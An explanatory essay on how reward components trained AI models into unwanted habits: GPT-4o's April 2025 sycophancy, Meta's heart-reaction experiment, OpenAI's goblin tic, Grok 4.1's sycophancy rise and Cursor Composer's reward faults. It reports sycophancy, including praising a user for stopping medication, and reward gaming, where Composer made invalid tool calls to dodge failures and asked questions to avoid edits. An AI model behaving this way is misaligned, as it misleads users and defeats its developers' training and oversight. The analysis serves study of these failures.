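GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it several times under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that reached all users on 25 April and made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, a change to how ChatGPT used its memory of a user, and a new reward component based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

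Before the release, tests of math, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test on live traffic, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behavior discourage it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

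The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings and users' choices between two answers. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, it raises both the reward during training and the model's score in the later A/B test.

Users quickly noticed the change. When one user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, it replied that it was "so proud" of him, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

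On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, had suggested that a prompt could not fully solve the problem because fine-tuning had put the sycophancy into the model's weights.

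Restoring the old version gave good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it reversed every change at once, so it can't show which part was responsible. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed and that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was or how much weight each component had. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

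OpenAI's two accounts also describe the thumbs data differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as already in use to teach OpenAI's models, and says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, published a few days later, calls the thumbs signal an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose training examples. Outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

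### How a new score can weaken an old one

A developer can weaken a reward component without changing it or its weight. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the primary reward model scores these 1 and 0. With a KL penalty of β = 1, ideal training makes the model give the frank answer 73% of the time.

The developer then adds a component based on thumbs ratings, which scores the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 1.5. The totals are now 1 and 1.5, and the frank answer's share falls to 38%. The primary reward model still scores the frank answer one point higher, but the new component outweighs that difference.

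With GRPO, a new reward component can weaken the effect of the primary score without favoring flattery, even if the new component is pure noise. If the two components vary equally and independently among the responses to a prompt, the standard deviation of their sum is about 1.41 times that of the primary score alone. GRPO divides by this larger number, so a given lead in the primary score counts for 29% less in each update. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, so either effect, or both, could have contributed.

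### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The closest thing to the missing experiment is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart emoji to a response, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

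| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell although its reward model and weight stayed the same, and safety scores fell too. The three reward models scored answers to separate sets of prompts, so no answer received both the heart reward and the helpfulness reward. But all the prompts trained the same policy, and what it learned from one set changed its answers to the others. The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages, because percentage changes in a Bradley-Terry score depend on its arbitrary zero point.

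People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. It had the most obvious fault of any version but also received the most hearts, so a team choosing a release by hearts alone would have picked it.

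Han and colleagues found that a lower weight avoided the repeated goodbyes, though the 9.7% gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%). They also suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. The experiment supports OpenAI's general claim that a reward based on user reactions can erode other qualities. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because the team measured how cheerful the answers were but did not test whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

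### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The second habit built up over several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

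Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a prompt telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On those figures, mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

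OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward component meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favor playful writing. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with a plainer word in the same response and scored it again, but it reports no such test. It also doesn't say how much higher the scores were. The policy may learn to use the words even if they don't raise the score, because reinforcement learning makes every token of a high-scoring response more likely.

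### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. This is consistent with creature words being heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions rise from 100 to 300 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it, both rates triple. If Nerdy responses are 2.5% of the total, they contain about 72% of the mentions both before and after the rise.

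This pattern could arise if training raised the logit for "goblin" by about the same amount whatever the prompt. An increase of 1.1 would triple the token's odds, making a rare word about three times as common everywhere. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training but reports no analysis of the model's internals that would confirm how it happened.

The habit could also spread through reused text. The policy wrote more responses with goblins because they scored well, and some of its responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples learns to mention goblins even without the Nerdy prompt or its reward, and its responses can then supply the next set of examples. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found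 that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop could have happened without any change to the model's weights. If two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy responses, turning off the Nerdy prompt would remove most of them.

OpenAI also removed the reward component and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

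Removing a reward stops training from strengthening a habit, but it doesn't reverse what the model has already learned. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a goblin and the reward gives those answers one extra point. At β = 1, ideal training raises their share to 2.7%. If the next model learns from these answers, it also starts at 2.7%. Training it with the extra point would raise the share to about 7%, while training it without the point leaves the share at 2.7%, because nothing in the reward favors answers without goblins. The KL penalty also helps preserve the habit, since it penalizes the policy for moving away from a starting point that already has it.

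OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still active during part of GPT-5.5's training, so the model is not a clear example of this. The goblins in its fine-tuning data could have caused the habit on their own, but the reward may have added to it.

Because GPT-5.5 was already trained, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that the model must not mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. It appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

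ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins to the TidBITS writer in May, including a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie" in a conversation about presentation software. This is one user's experience, but it is what we would expect from Parakhin's point about weights and prompts.

### Doubts about OpenAI's explanation

Some outsiders had investigated before OpenAI published its account. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena confirmed the rise in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed the words. Arena's finding is independent evidence of the habit but not of its cause.

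The same post describes an hour of experiments that produced few mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked to name a creature starting with G, and it never mentioned a goblin in ten open-ended conversations about fantasy and adventure. The post treats these results as evidence against the theory that training on preferences caused the habit, and suggests that coding personas may bring it out.

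These results are weak evidence against OpenAI's explanation. Ten samples will miss a habit that appears in 1% of responses about 90% of the time. Naming an animal is also a different task from choosing a metaphor while explaining something. But the post's conclusion is close to OpenAI's, since a coding assistant may write in much the same style that the Nerdy prompt produces.

Other theories concern where the goblins first came from. One is that models trying too hard to write well overuse a few vivid tricks. Commenters on the post also point out that programmers have long blamed faults on gremlins and similar creatures. OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for nerdy, playful writing favored these words, and either theory could fill that gap. They are weaker explanations for why mentions rose so sharply across successive models.

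*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary from May 2026, accepts OpenAI's diagnosis but argues that other unintended effects of rewards could be much harder to detect. OpenAI could find this habit by searching for a single word, which wouldn't work if a reward had changed how often a model calls tools or how confident it sounds. The commentary suggests that such effects are probably much more common than the known cases, which is plausible, but it offers no data.

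### Disclosures from xAI and Cursor

Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, had results similar to those in the GPT-4o case. *Grok 4.1* (2025) says xAI used reasoning models as reward models in new ways to improve style, personality and helpfulness. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred the new model to its predecessor 64.78% of the time.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy also increased. The test asks factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate was 0.07 for Grok 4, 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.23 without it. The rate of dishonest answers under pressure rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46. xAI says it trained the model to be less sycophantic and gives no reason for the increase. The new reward models could be responsible, but xAI doesn't report a version trained without them.

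Cursor, a company that makes coding software, trains its model Composer on signals from users' interactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two faults in the reward. In the first, the training program discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

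Discarded examples can have this effect even though they receive no reward. Training on a failed attempt with a valid call makes similar attempts less likely, and the lost probability goes to other outputs. Broken calls were discarded, so they were never made less likely in this way and their share could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and asking a clarifying question instead carried no penalty. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior, but they don't say exactly how and report no controlled comparison. However, Composer kept training on new interactions after each fix, so the corrected reward could directly counteract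 the habit. OpenAI, by contrast, found the source of the goblins only after GPT-5.5's training had begun.
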